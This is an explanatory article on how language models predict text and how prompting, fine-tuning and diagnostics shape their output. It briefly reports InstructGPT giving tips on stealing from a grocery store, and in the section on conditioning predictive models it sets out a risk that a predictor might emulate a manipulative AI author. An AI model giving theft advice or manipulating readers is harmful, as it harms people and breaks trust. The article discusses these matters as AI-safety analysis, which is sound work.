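# From an ideal text predictor to a useful language model: how fine-tuning and prompting bridge the gap

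## Next-token prediction and the ways of steering it

A language model is a computer program that estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the beginning of a passage. It can write by picking a likely word, adding it to the passage, and repeating. But likely text is not always useful. When researchers at OpenAI gave their 2020 model GPT-3 the question "How can I steal from a grocery store without getting caught?", it produced four more questions, including how to get away with murder and how to win back an ex-girlfriend. When asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it responded with three more story assignments. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, printed both samples beside the output of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that they had trained further to follow instructions. InstructGPT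 wrote the story and answered the question about stealing by giving tips.

Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts to show off InstructGPT, but they drew GPT-3's output at random, so the samples show that GPT-3 does this, but not how often. It does this because it learned to predict web pages, where a question often sits among other questions. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, described such output as a guess at the pattern if the prompt were "text on a random webpage". A second question can be a good prediction of what comes next on such a page without being useful to the person who typed the first one.

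### Tokens and the probability of a text

A language model predicts tokens, each of which may be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. A separate program, the tokenizer, divides the text into tokens before the model processes it. Common words get their own tokens, while rare ones are split into several. In *The difference between tokens and words* (2025), "trumpet" is one token, "Mangione" is two and "flugelhorn" is four. Spaces and capitals also affect the token, so "World" at the start of a sentence and "world" in the middle of one are different tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. A model's vocabulary is the full list of tokens it can produce. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists vocabulary sizes from 32,000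 for Meta's Llama 2 to 201,088 for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

For every token in the vocabulary, the model gives a probability that it comes next. The chain rule of probability turns these one-step predictions into the probability of a whole text of n tokens:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here P(x₂ | x₁) means the probability of the second token given the first. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the example "So long and thanks for". Their illustrative model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next token and 0.77 to "the" after "all". The continuation "all the" therefore has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

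The rule is exact, so a program that predicts only one token ahead also defines a probability for every complete document and, given a prompt, for every possible reply. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) mentions one pathological exception, a predictor that gives some probability to texts that never end. Researchers call this kind of model autoregressive because each prediction depends on the tokens before it, including those the model itself has produced.

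### The forward pass, sampling and temperature

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, describe the transformer as a fixed stack of blocks. The model first turns each token of the passage so far into a list of numbers. In every block, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier positions into later ones, and a small network then transforms each position separately. After the last block, the model converts the numbers at the final position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

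One such run is called a forward pass, and it yields the probabilities for a single token. Designers choose the number of blocks, or layers, before training. The base model in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which learned from historical text, has 32 layers and 7.24 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It uses all 32 layers to predict the word after "thanks for", and it would use the same 32 to predict the last digit of a long multiplication. A longer passage gives attention more text to draw on and takes more computation to process, but the number of layers stays the same.

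The forward pass produces only probabilities, so a separate rule has to pick the token. The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Jurafsky and Martin report that this makes the text generic and often repetitive. The alternative is sampling, which draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities. Its drawback is that a vocabulary contains many odd tokens, each very improbable but together likely enough to matter. If they share 1 per cent of the probability at every step, a passage of 100 tokens has about a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one.

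Temperature is a dial between these two rules. The sampling program divides every logit by a number τ before the softmax:

P(token i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Jurafsky and Martin calculate the effect of temperature (τ) for a toy vocabulary of four words with logits 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. The top word has probability 0.44 at τ = 1, 0.59 at τ = 0.5, 0.95 at τ = 0.1 and 0.27 at τ = 10, which is close to an even split among the four. Only sampling at τ = 1 draws from the distribution the model learned. A lower temperature favours words the model already rates as likely, whether or not they are right. It is often still useful. Ouyang and colleagues sampled GPT-3 at 0.7 because it performed poorly at higher temperatures, but they could sample InstructGPT at 1.

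### What pre-training minimises

Pre-training sets the model's parameters using a very large body of text, most of it from the web. At each position, the training program gives the model the true preceding tokens, looks up the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, and computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. It then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. The next token in the text serves as the label, so nobody has to label the data and the corpus can be very large. The 1913 model, which is small by current standards, trained on about 140 billion tokens, going over its corpus roughly two and a half times. Unlike in training, where the preceding tokens always come from real text, a model in use continues from its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes.

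With logarithms to base 2, the loss comes out in bits and measures surprise. A token that the model gave a probability of 1 costs 0 bits, a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and one quarter costs 2. (Training software usually uses natural logarithms, which changes only the unit.) The average over many tokens is the cross-entropy loss. Write p for the true probabilities of the next token in a given context and q for the model's. Then

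cross-entropy = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x)

and adding and subtracting Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) splits it in two:

cross-entropy = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) + Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

The part that contains only p is the entropy, the uncertainty in the text itself. The part that compares p with q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q), which measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise.

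Suppose that after "Yesterday, the weather was" real writers continue with "nice" 70 per cent of the time and with "bad" 30 per cent. The entropy is −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 = 0.881 bits. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has a loss of exactly 1 bit whichever word comes next, so its KL divergence is 1 − 0.881 = 0.119 bits. The table also includes a model that matches the true probabilities and one that gives the more common word far too high a probability.

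| Model's probabilities ("nice" / "bad") | Entropy | KL divergence | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.881 | 0 | 0.881 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 1.000 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.881 | 1.122 | 2.003 |

The entropy is irreducible, so even a perfect predictor, whose probabilities equal the true ones, would have a loss of 0.881 bits here. The rest of the loss is the KL divergence, which arises because the model's probabilities differ from the true ones, and it is the only part that better training can reduce. Kong and colleagues split the loss the same way in their analysis of transformers and treat the divergence as the excess risk.

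KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. For the overconfident model in the last row, KL(p‖q) is 1.122 bits, but KL(q‖p) is 0.446 bits. Pre-training minimises KL(p‖q), which grows very large when a model gives almost no probability to something that people do write.

The irreducible entropy also depends on the context. Kong and colleagues give the example of a passage ending with friends who "ordered a". If an earlier sentence places them in a bar, the next word is probably "beer" or "cocktail". Without that sentence, they could just as well have ordered a three-course menu. Adding relevant context lowers the entropy, and no change to the model can make up for missing context.

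Nobody knows p for real text, so we cannot tell from a model's loss alone how much of it is entropy and how much is KL divergence. Comparing two models is safer, because if they use the same tokenizer and predict the same text, the entropy cancels and the difference between their losses is the difference between their KL divergences.

A low loss also doesn't guarantee a good answer. Wagner and Abend distinguish distribution estimation, which aims to match the probabilities in the data, from response prediction, which aims to produce one correct output. If a coin lands heads more often than tails, a model that matches the data must still give tails its share of the probability, but the best guess for the next toss is always heads. The overconfident model in the table has the worst loss of the three, yet it would be good at guessing the weather because it nearly always picks the more common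 word.

Pre-training produces a base model, which predicts text and has not been tuned to follow instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it correctly continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an online gambling law, plant breeders' rights and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, gave the name and the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models produced the right fact, but the base model lacked the tendency to stop once it had answered.

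### Four ways to steer a base model

A **prompt** is the text that the model continues. It changes which continuations are likely without changing the model's parameters. This is an instance of conditioning, which in statistics means restricting or reweighting a distribution by evidence. Because base models have no training in taking turns, *The Assistant Axis* (2026) got them to describe themselves by giving them the start of a self-description to finish. When Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a news article followed by three numbered questions, it gave numbered answers, though it got the first one wrong.

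**Supervised fine-tuning** (SFT) continues training with the same cross-entropy loss on a much smaller set of example prompts and good replies. InstructGPT's set had about 13,000 training prompts, with replies written by hired labellers. The model still learns to predict text, but in this text an answer follows each question.

**Reinforcement learning on a reward** trains the model on whole replies it writes itself, without needing example replies to copy. Each reply receives a score, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained on people's comparisons of replies. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from a program that checks the answer.

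Fine-tuning can take far less compute and data than pre-training. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that InstructGPT's fine-tuning used less than 2 per cent as much of both, and suggests that it mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. Lambert finds that view useful for light tuning but expects it to fit the leading models less well as reinforcement learning takes a growing share of their compute.

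**Written reasoning**, or chain of thought, is the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. Each token in these steps takes another forward pass, and later passes can use the tokens already written, so the model can do more computation before answering than a single pass allows. Users can prompt a model to write such steps, and developers can train it to do so routinely. In reasoning models, much of this text is hidden from the user, although OpenAI bills for it as output.

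## What a perfect predictor of text would do, and what it would leave undone

If pre-training reduced the KL divergence between the model and real text to zero, the model would be a perfect predictor, with the lowest loss possible for anything that reads only the text. It would still make errors that matter, because writers know things they have not yet written down.

### Three distributions

The writer of a letter that begins "The test results came back, and they were" knows the results, but the letter does not yet contain them. Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, separates three probability distributions that are easy to confuse in a case like this. Below, x stands for the text so far and z for the circumstances outside it that affect the next token, such as the facts and the writer's beliefs and aims.

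The full process, p_full(next | x, z), gives the probability of each next token given the text x and the circumstances z. Given this particular writer and the results they have, the next word is close to certain.

The text-only law averages the circumstances out, weighting each by how probable it is given the text:

p_text(next | x) = Σ p_full(next | x, z) · p(z | x), summed over all z

For the letter, this is the share of all such letters that go on with "normal", "positive" and so on.

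The model's own distribution, which the trained network computes, differs from the text-only law because the data, the network and the training run are all finite.

A perfect predictor matches the text-only law rather than the full process, and more data or a larger network would not change this, because z is missing from the input. The text-only law agrees with the full process only where the text already determines everything in z that affects the next token, a condition Corielli calls local sufficiency. The sufficiency gap is the error that remains for a perfect text predictor when this condition fails.

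Linguists have long argued over a related limit. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable and picks up the words two people exchange, but cannot observe the world they share. They argued that it could not learn what the words mean. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) recounts the story and gives a mathematical version, in which systems trained on text without its context learn "provably impoverished representations of intended meaning". It also points out that the most capable models no longer train on text alone. Images and other data move some of z into the input.

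### A worked example: the hidden coin

In Corielli's example, a predictor receives a sequence of tokens, each either 0 or 1. A hidden regime determines how each token is generated. In the alternating regime, each token is the opposite of the one before, while in the random regime, each is chosen by a fair coin toss. The regime tends to persist from one token to the next but can switch.

A run such as 0, 1, 0 is evidence for the alternating regime, though a fair coin also produces it fairly often. If the regime never switched and both were equally likely at the start, each alternation would double the odds, since it has probability 1 in one regime and one half in the other. Two alternations would bring the odds to 4 to 1, which is a weight of 0.8 on the alternating regime. With that weight, the probability that the next token alternates again is

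0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

This is the right answer given the text, because 90 per cent of passages with this history continue with another alternation. The entropy of the prediction is 0.469 bits.

Now suppose the regime is actually random. The next token is then a fair coin flip, with an entropy of 1 bit, and the predictor is 0.531 bits more certain than the facts warrant. Corielli calls this false authority. Poor training doesn't cause it, since the prediction follows correctly from the text.

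Corielli measures the gap as this difference between two entropies, which works when the predictor is overconfident. But the difference changes sign when the regime is alternating, because the true entropy is then 0 bits and the predictor is underconfident. Comparing average losses avoids this problem. On passages with this history, a predictor given the regime would have an average loss of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 bits per token, while the perfect text predictor has 0.469. The missing information raises the average loss by 0.269 bits per token.

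The predictor gives 0.9 in both cases because its probability depends only on the text, so its output does not show which case applies. A reader who takes the 0.9 as a measure of certainty about this particular sequence will be misled one time in five, and cannot tell when by inspecting the probabilities more closely.

### Why temperature cannot help and evidence can

Corielli proves that, in general, temperature reshapes the probabilities a predictor already has and adds no information about the regime. If the predictor is overconfident, raising the temperature to τ = 2 lowers the 0.9 to 0.75, which is closer to the fair coin, but it also raises the chance of a wrong token from 10 to 25 per cent when the regime is alternating. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts those errors to about 1 per cent but raises the 0.9 to 0.988, which is even further from the fair coin if the regime is random.

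New evidence does add information. Suppose a signal reports the regime and is right with probability γ, which Corielli calls its fidelity. A fidelity of one half is noise, and a fidelity of 1 reveals the regime outright. The signal could come from a retrieved document, a calculator, a laboratory measurement or a human expert. Let w be the weight that the text alone puts on the alternating regime. If the signal reports "random", Bayes' theorem gives the new odds of alternating to random:

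[w / (1 − w)] × [(1 − γ) / γ]

With w = 0.8 and γ = 0.9, the odds fall from 4:1 to 4:9, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.31. The probability of another alternation becomes 0.31 + 0.69 × 0.5, or about 0.65. The odds favour the random regime when the expression is below 1, which simplifies to γ > w. So the signal can overturn the text-based weight only if its fidelity is higher than that weight, which here is 0.8.

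| Fidelity of a signal reporting "random" | Weight left on the alternating regime | Probability of another alternation | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.469 |
| 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.575 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.811 |
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.931 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.000 |

The probability changes smoothly, with no jump at 0.8. Only a perfect signal closes the gap completely, and an imperfect one can also do harm. A signal with fidelity 0.9 is wrong one time in ten. If it reports "alternating" when the regime is random, the predictor's probability of another alternation rises from 0.9 to about 0.99.

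Corielli also requires that the predictor has learned how such signals relate to the text that follows. Otherwise, a search result pasted into a prompt can contain the decisive fact and still not change the continuation. The toy model is defined as having already learned this, so it can't be used to estimate how often real models meet the requirement.

The example has two tokens and two regimes, and it gives no estimate of how large the gap is for ordinary writing. But it suggests that the gap should be small in programming, where the earlier code, error messages and test results put much of the relevant state into the text, and a compiler can check the output. The gap should be very large for a question about an event that nobody has yet described.

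### Likely text, true chances and the best answer

People often want something other than likely text from a model. They may want the true chances of an event, or the best single answer, as with Wagner and Abend's biased coin, which lands heads, say, 60 per cent of the time.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. A user who wants a natural continuation of "I tossed the coin and it came up" needs the model to say "heads" as often as people write it in such sentences, which may be well above 60 per cent of the time. Wagner and Abend cite Gupta and colleagues (2025), who found that models favour heads even when the prompt describes the coin as fair. A user who wants the coin's true chances needs the model to give heads a probability of 0.6. Someone placing a bet should always say heads, which is right 60 per cent of the time, whereas guessing at random with 60–40 odds is right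 only 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

A perfect predictor gives the probability that a text will be written. Its probabilities would equal the true chances of events only if the text consisted of faithful reports by people who saw what happened and always wrote it down. But real writers leave out what seems obvious. Wagner and Abend give the example of bananas, which language models tend to describe as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

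Writers also disagree, and some are wrong. In a 2022 survey of American adults, roughly 80 per cent said the Earth is round, 10 per cent said it is flat and 10 per cent were unsure. A model that matched these proportions would reflect the population accurately, but in about one conversation in ten it would give the useless answer that the Earth is flat, possibly with complete confidence.

The wording of a prompt can make the likely text coincide with the best answer. Suppose the text describes a rational person who knows the coin favors heads, has not seen the toss and must guess. That person says heads every time, so a perfect predictor of their words gives heads a probability near 1. Wagner and Abend apply the same reasoning to grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", the probability of "are" should match how often people continue that way. If the prompt instead asks which word is most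 likely to come next, "are" should get nearly all the probability, as long as it is the most common continuation. Researchers who found a mismatch between the two probabilities had treated it as a defect in the model, but Wagner and Abend argue that the two prompts call for different responses.

A model's probability of producing an answer can differ from the probability that the answer is right. Suppose a model can give one birth date a 0.6 probability of being correct, and every other date is much less likely. If the model aims for accuracy, it should give that date every time, so its probability of producing the date is near 1 even though the date has only a 0.6 chance of being right. Wagner and Abend think the only method that aims at the true chances of events is asking the model to write down a probability. But this method depends heavily on how good the model is, and a pure text predictor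 would write whatever number a writer would probably have given.

### Conditioning a predictor on observations

If the prompt determines which part of the text-only distribution the predictor samples, a well-chosen prompt might be enough. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) develops a proposal of this kind, based on a predictor that forecasts what a set of cameras will show. For a language model, the "camera" is the whole process that turns events in the world into web pages, then collects, filters and tokenizes those pages. Prompting the model amounts to conditioning its prediction on the camera having recorded a certain text. The continuation then reflects all the states of the world that could have produced that text, weighted by how probable they are.

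Hubinger and colleagues call this an observation conditional. It can specify that a text appeared but not that the text is true, which limits everything the method can do, but the method is still powerful. For example, given a document in which a researcher starts a project, we can ask the predictor for the report from a year later, and a good prediction has to account for the work done in between. They would use this to get the most useful text that humans might plausibly write, and their main example is AI safety research.

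Hubinger and colleagues tried the idea on text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had tuned with RLHF. Under the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it generated a statement that there is unfortunately no single solution, which is a fair prediction of what such an article would contain. When they added "ARC Technical Report" to the heading, after the Alignment Research Center, a safety research organisation, the model produced an introduction announcing a full solution. A few words about the source can therefore change the kind of document that follows. They acknowledge that this does not show the second document was the model's best attempt at a solution. The model's tuning also makes the result harder to interpret.

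A bolder request is for a research paper from the future, say a 2050 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. If this worked, it would deliver decades of progress at once. But the training text contains nothing written in 2050, though it does contain stories, jokes and forecasts with such dates. The most likely author of a page dated 2050 is therefore someone alive today who is pretending. In the terms of Corielli's example, the date is a poor signal, since a pretender would write it as readily as a real author from 2050. A perfect predictor would correctly continue the pretence.

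Hubinger and colleagues saw behavior consistent with this in GPT-3.5. Even when explicitly told to write from a future date, the model tended to use "today" to mean the actual present. They also asked text-davinci-002, another version, whether newspaper articles were authentic. It often judged an article inauthentic when the date was after 2022, though it had accepted the same article with an earlier date. The pattern was inconsistent, and the model could reject an article dated 2050 but accept it when dated 2100. It also missed obvious clues, accepting reports of midterm elections in years without any and of snow in New York in July. Hubinger and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and only weakly believe that the model treats text about the future as fiction.

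They suggest several repairs. Developers could train on text in order of date, so that the model always predicts later writing from earlier writing, although it would then mostly practice predicting a short time ahead. Developers could also label every training document with its date and web address, then put a future date in the label when using the model. But a label is only evidence of where a document came from, so this works only if the labels in training are reliably genuine. A user can also add evidence to the prompt, such as news coverage of the paper or signed endorsements from experts, to make it less probable that the paper is a joke or a story.

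Including more evidence of success in the prompt raises a different difficulty, because an improbable text is likely to have an unusual source. An exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from exceptional human players in 1990, but from a computer by 2022. Similarly, if a prompt describes a brilliant solution to a problem humans have failed to solve, the most probable author may be an AI, which might not have good intentions. Hubinger and colleagues regard this as the major challenge for their proposal. Even if the predictor itself is not dangerous, its output could be, because a good prediction of what a manipulative system would write could also manipulate readers.

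Asking only for text that people could plausibly write today avoids much of this risk but limits what the predictor will produce. If no current author could do a task, the most likely text is a failed attempt, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that this holds even if the predictor could do better.

### Whether human authors set a ceiling

That limit applies to what the predictor writes. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that training on human text does not limit a model's capability to that of the humans who wrote it, because predicting a text can be harder than producing it.

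One of Yudkowsky's examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The person who made the list could multiply 101 by 103 to get 10,403, but the predictor sees 10,403 first and has to find the factors. For large primes, multiplying is easy and factoring is extremely hard. Yudkowsky did not expect the models of the time to manage it, but any progress they made would lower their loss. Similarly, a scientist writes the results section of a paper after running the experiment, while a perfect predictor would have to work out the likely result as well as possible. When a person makes a mistake, the predictor has to anticipate that particular mistake. Writers may also spend hours on a passage that the model must predict in one forward pass per token.

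*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* extends the argument from authors to everything that affects their text. The web contains many games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. Even if a person typed in the moves, predicting them well requires playing chess at Stockfish's level. The essay claims only that human authorship does not rule out a language model learning to play this well, not that one would.

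A reply under Yudkowsky's post accepts his conclusion but rejects part of his reasoning. Yudkowsky had called it "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human. The commenter objects that a task has no fixed difficulty until someone specifies how well it must be done. On this view, human brains also predict their sensory input, and doing that perfectly would be as hard as predicting the web perfectly. The commenter thinks people and language models differ in how they use limited resources. A model with limited capacity would waste it by trying to anticipate random slips, much as a person would by trying to predict lottery numbers. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only to refute the claim that imitation stops at human level, which the commenter also rejects.

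Another objection, raised by a reviewer on a later copy of the post, is that the argument supports a claim about the training task, while the title's "GPTs are predictors" is a claim about what training produces. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar distinction, arguing that humans are predictors of sense data in the same sense that AI is a predictor of tokens. The reviewer also thought the question had become academic by 2024, since developers no longer trained models on human text alone. That is largely right for current models, but the question still matters for the perfect predictor and for any argument that starts from one.

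A perfect predictor would need extraordinary ability, but only some of it would appear in its output. Suppose a text lists products of primes, each followed by its factors. The author could choose the primes first and multiply them, but the predictor would see the product first and have to factor it, which the author might have been unable to do. It would write the correct factors because they are the likely continuation. If asked to prove a theorem that no one in the corpus could prove, it would probably write a flawed proof or an apology, because that is what usually follows such a request. A comment under *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* imagines getting around this with a prompt that introduces a thoroughly checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had then proved. This is a request for a text from the future, and its success would depend on whether a real proof was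 a more likely continuation than a fake one.

A model's output can also be better than its sources. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a transformer on records of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in its data. They attribute this to sampling at low temperature. If players find the best move 60 per cent of the time and spread their errors evenly over four bad moves, at 10 per cent each, a perfect predictor at τ = 1 plays like the average player. Halving the temperature squares each probability before rescaling, which raises the best move's probability to 0.36 / (0.36 + 4 × 0.01), or 90 per cent. The improvement depends on the players making different mistakes. If 60 per cent of them made the same mistake, a low temperature would make the model repeat it nearly every time. Lowering the temperature also cannot supply facts that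 are missing from the text.

### Solomonoff induction

The idea of prediction without limits on resources has an exact form. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a method that considers every possible computer program and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

The probability that a token follows x is M(x followed by the token) divided by M(x). Short programs count most, so the method favours simple explanations, and each new token removes the programs that predicted something else. If a computable rule generates the probabilities of the text, the method's predictions converge on them. Unlike any language model, the method also guarantees that its total expected excess loss, over all the tokens it predicts, is at most about the length in bits of the shortest program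 for that rule.

No computer can run the method either. The sum includes programs that compute forever without printing another symbol, and no general procedure can identify them all. A computer can approximate M(x) from below by running more programs for longer, but it can never compute how close the approximation is. *The Limit of Language Models* makes the corresponding point that a trained network may not reach a limit that exists in principle, because the data and the architecture restrict what it learns.

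Even Solomonoff's method would have a sufficiency gap, since it works only from the symbols it receives. Given a long enough sequence from Corielli's two regimes, it would learn the probabilities of both and how often they switch. But whenever the history implied a 0.8 probability that the alternating regime was active, it would still assign a probability of about 0.9 to another alternation, even when a coin toss determined the next token.

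## Finding out where a real model falls short

Suppose a company's assistant names the wrong weekday for the end of a client's contract. The prompt may not include the end date, in which case even a perfect predictor could only guess. If the date is there, the model may never have learned how to work out the weekday from a date. It may have learned the method but need more computation than it can do in the single forward pass that produces the answer. Or it may be able to give the right weekday but rarely do so, because text like the prompt usually continues in some other way.

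A model can give a wrong answer because the context lacks necessary information, because its weights (the model's parameters) lack the knowledge or skill, because it does too little computation per token, or because it assigns a low probability to a good answer it could produce. The fix depends on the cause. Training will not supply the date of a private contract, for example, and a longer prompt may not make up for a missing skill. Four tests that take fairly little effort help identify the cause.

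| Test | Result | Likely cause of the original error |
|---|---|---|
| Add the facts to the prompt | The answer becomes right | Missing information |
| Sample many answers | A few are right | Good answer available but improbable |
| Let the model write out steps | The answer becomes right | Too little computation per token |
| Fine-tune on a few examples | Accuracy jumps | Good answer available but improbable |
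| Fine-tune on a few examples | Accuracy barely moves | Missing knowledge or skill |

Several causes can act at once, and every result in the table has other possible explanations, so it helps to change one thing at a time. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) treats a reply as the output of a pipeline that includes a tokenizer, a network and a sampling rule, and tests a suspected fault by changing one stage and comparing the replies. It also points out that a model's failure does not prove that its architecture makes the task impossible, since a trained model may not have learned a task even when its architecture has been proven capable of it.

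### Adding the facts

The cleanest version of this test is to state the contract's end date in the prompt in one plain sentence. If the model then gives the right weekday, the error came from the sufficiency gap, and a search tool or a fuller prompt should fix it.

If the answer is still wrong, the model may not have used the date, especially if the user pasted in all forty pages of the contract. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) sorts such failures by comparing the passages a model cites with those that hold the evidence. If the model cites none of the right passages, it failed to find the evidence. If it cites some but misses a necessary one or adds many irrelevant ones, it failed to select the evidence. If the citations are right but the answer is wrong, it failed to combine the evidence or to produce the right value or format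 from it, which suggests a lack of skill or computation. Citations are an imperfect guide to what the model used, since it can cite a passage that had no influence on its answer.

A right answer can also mislead, because when the fact is public, the model may have stored it in its weights and failed to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in 13 models. To test storage, they gave the model the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, and had it continue the text or answer a question. To test recall, they removed the passage and asked four questions that covered the fact in both directions, such as where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A fact counted as stored if the model was right more than half the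 time on either passage task, and as known only if it was right that often on all four questions.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5 per cent of those from the most visited, but it recalled only 63 per cent of the stored facts from the least visited pages, against 85 per cent from the most visited. So when a model seems to lack a fact that the user then has to supply, it often has the fact stored but fails to recall it. Supplying the fact helps in either case, but a developer who responded to a recall failure by adding pre-training data would be fixing the wrong problem. These figures probably overstate the models' knowledge in general, since Wikipedia is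 a standard part of training data and more obscure sources are not.

### Sampling many times

A base model that gets a question about a contract may write "Please see the attached document" in most samples and answer in only a few. Drawing many samples shows whether the right answer is within reach. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others, then all k are wrong with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and

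pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each sample has a 0.02 probability of being correct, the chance of getting at least one correct answer is 2 per cent with one sample, about 64 per cent with 50 independent samples and about 98 per cent with 200.

Best-of-N sampling draws N answers, scores each and returns the one with the highest score. If the score comes from a program that always recognises a correct answer, the success rate of best-of-N equals pass@N. Without such a checker, a pass@200 of 98 per cent means only that the 200 answers probably include a correct one, which is of little use to someone who cannot tell which one it is.

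The pass@k formula has to be applied to each question before averaging. If the success rate for a single sample is 2 per cent on every question, pass@200 is about 98 per cent. If it is 4 per cent on half of the questions and zero on the rest, the average is still 2 per cent, but pass@200 is about 50 per cent.

Guessing can inflate the result when a question has few possible answers. A program that picks one of the seven days of the week at random, for example, has a pass@20 of about 95 per cent. For such questions, somebody has to read some of the successful samples and check that the reasoning supports the answer, as *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) recommends.

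Repeated failure does not prove that a model cannot solve a problem. A model with a 0.02 chance of success on each attempt will fail 64 times in a row about 27 per cent of the time. Qu trained three small models on two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding 3 to the first digit and dropping any carry. The models learned to carry out either operation almost perfectly. But when 150 new problems required them to combine the two, all three models failed every problem in 64 attempts each. Qu then trained them on such problems with reinforcement learning, rewarding only fully correct solutions. Two of the models learned nothing. The third, Gemma 3 1B, solved an average of 48 per cent of the new problems on a single attempt, over three runs. It improved because it had solved six of a separate set of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which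 gave the training some correct solutions to reward.

Testing the parts of a task separately, as Qu did, can show whether a model lacks a skill or only the ability to combine skills. But this test can miss a skill that the model uses only within a larger task. Some of Qu's models had learned the adding operation only from combined problems. They used it correctly within some complete solutions but scored close to zero when asked to perform it alone. Another way to find where a model has trouble is to give it the first few steps of a correct solution and measure how often it completes the rest. If its success rate rises sharply once the prompt includes a certain step, that step was probably the difficulty.

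### Written steps and the limits of computation

If the assistant names the right weekday only after writing out the calculation, a single forward pass probably didn't provide enough computation. Writing out the steps adds more, because each token brings another pass. A perfect predictor has no such limit, however long the derivation.

A pseudorandom generator shows how much difference the limit on computing time makes. It is a short program that expands a random seed of, for example, 256 bits into a sequence of a million bits. An observer with unlimited time could run it on all 2²⁵⁶ possible seeds, discard those that disagree with the first few hundred bits, and predict the rest with certainty. The observer's total surprise would be 256 bits. But no program that runs in a practical amount of time (formally, time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length) can reliably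 tell a good generator's output from coin tosses. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a program's total surprise must be close to the full million bits. The proof assumes that such generators exist, which modern cryptography also relies on but nobody has proved.

To measure what an observer with limited time can predict, they select, from all programs that can give probabilities for the data within the time limit, the one with the smallest total of program length and remaining surprise. The remaining surprise is the time-bounded entropy, or how random the data looks to that observer. The program's length is the epiplexity, or how much structure the observer can learn from the data. The generator's output has nearly the highest possible time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the selected program treats every bit as a fair coin toss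 and is very short.

Once the early bits have determined the seed, the true probabilities of the later ones are 0 and 1, so their entropy is zero and a model's entire loss on them is KL divergence. But no amount of training will reduce that loss unless the model can also do far more computation.

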